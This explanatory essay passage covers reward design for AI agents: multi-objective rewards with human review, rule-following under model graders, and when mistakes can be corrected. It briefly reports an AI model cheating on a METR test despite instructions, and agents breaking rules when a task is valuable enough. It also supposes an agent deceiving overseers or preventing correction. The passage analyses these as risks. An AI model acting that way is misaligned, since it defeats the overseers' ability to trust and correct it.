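Vamplew and colleagues expect people to get the reward wrong at first, and to disagree about it or change their minds later. Their case for vector rewards includes a cycle of review and adjustment. An agent learns a set of policies, each best for a different trade-off between its objectives. The users or their representatives choose one, and the agent carries it out and explains the trade-off it made. An overseer then reviews the results and adjusts the choice.

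The fitness assistant could learn three programmes, scored separately for fitness and free time: a hard one (9, 2), a moderate one (7, 6) and a gentle one (4, 8). A keen user starts with the hard programme and regrets it after a month. The assistant has already learned the moderate programme, so it can switch the user to it the same day.

Separate scores also make a review more informative. If the user is unhappy, the assistant can report that it traded free time for fitness and describe what the user would have given up under the alternatives. With a single reward, it could report only that the hard programme had the highest expected score.

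But the review can't adjust an objective that isn't on the list. If nobody included sore knees, all three programmes may be bad for the user's knees, and switching between them won't help. The overseer can add the objective, but the assistant then has to learn about it. The paint shaker would also still work if fitness is still measured by recorded steps, because dividing a reward into parts doesn't make the individual measurements more accurate.

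The group suggests that when the agent faces an unfamiliar trade-off, it ask a responsible person or shut down safely. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory, where the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, there is no time to ask, and people can only review the decision afterwards. The group admits that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, but still prefers imperfect oversight to none.

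### Written rules and model graders

Developers in 2025 and 2026 combine several of these sources. Automatic checks score tasks such as mathematics and programming. For conduct, developers write down how the model should behave and have other models grade its answers. For example, DeepSeek mixes fixed rules with rubrics, and OpenAI uses graders that reward stopping safely.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes two common uses of written guidance. A model specification can rank instructions, so that a rule of conduct takes priority over a user's request. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses written principles to revise and grade a model's answers, then trains the model on the resulting preferences. A few pages of text can cover situations that nobody has measured or compared, because the grader already understands ordinary language.

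A written rule affects behaviour only if training makes the model follow it. In METR's test, for example, telling o3 not to cheat made no difference. Graders that apply the rules are also proxies, and even the stronger grader in the earlier rubric experiments gave credit for some bad answers.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a task and a rule conflict. Brennan and colleagues analyse an agent that weighs the two with fixed weights. If *T* is what the task is worth and *C* is what the rule is worth, and both have a weight of 1, the chance that the agent breaks the rule to finish the task is

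$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - C)}}$$

With the rule worth 5, the agent breaks it about 2% of the time for a task worth 1, half the time for a task worth 5, and over 99% of the time for a task worth 10. People may think the rule should hold however valuable the task is, but under any fixed weights that make the agent respond to the task's value, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. Brennan and colleagues point out that a learned reward can be more flexible because it can set a different trade-off for each situation.

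They also compare learned conduct with a strict prohibition. In their model, an agent learns from experience how often people reward the task and how often they reward following the rule. It then enters a setting that rewards only finished tasks, which resembles a developer adding more training with automatic checks. If the agent remembers all its experience, it takes about 100 contrary lessons to reverse the effect of 100 lessons in conduct. But the first violation will probably come much sooner, after about

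$$\sqrt{2 \times 100 \times \ln 2} \approx 12$$

lessons. In experiments with small neural networks, those that kept training on their full history held out fairly well. Networks trained only on the newest example were breaking the rule almost every time after three or four contrary lessons for each situation.

Language models may not behave like this, and the model also assumes that agents can't manipulate their evaluators or ask for clarification. It is still reasonable to advise developers who follow conduct training with a long run of task training to include some conduct training in that run and test for violations throughout. A strict prohibition would by construction survive later training, but nobody could correct it through experience if it were mistaken.

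### How much to specify, and how late to correct it

The proposals ask for different things from people and leave different chances to fix a mistake:

| Approach | What people supply | When they can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rewards from measurements | A goal, usable measurements and reports of satisfaction | After someone notices, if the agent doesn't prevent the change |
| Reward learned from choices | Many comparisons | In testing, or later with new comparisons and more training |
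| Inverse reward design | A reward, the setting it was written for and a range of possible goals | Before the agent acts, if it recognises that something is new |
| Separate objectives with reviews | A list of objectives and a choice between trade-offs | At the next review, and without retraining if the objective is on the list |
| Written rules with model graders | Rules, and graders that apply them correctly | In training, or later with new rules and more training |

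The less users specify, the more they usually have to correct. A user who only says "improve my fitness" hasn't mentioned sleep, free time or knees, and has to complain about each as it goes wrong. That is acceptable when mistakes are small and reversible, such as a month of walks scheduled too late in the day. Silver and Sutton are right that an adaptive reward will serve that user better than a fixed one.

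Correcting an agent later isn't enough when a single mistake does permanent harm. People then need safeguards in place before the agent acts, such as prohibitions, caution about unfamiliar options, or limits on what the agent can do. They can combine these with an adaptable reward. For example, the fitness assistant could learn from its user's complaints about sleep but be unable to lock doors or change medication. Its designer would have to specify only the few actions too dangerous to learn about by trial and error.

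Any correction also depends on someone recognising the mistake. The user will eventually notice a tracker on a paint shaker. But if the assistant recommends a supplement that makes the user feel better while slowly damaging the kidneys, the user's satisfaction rises and the reward adapts in the wrong direction. A blood test would reveal the damage if someone thought to order one.
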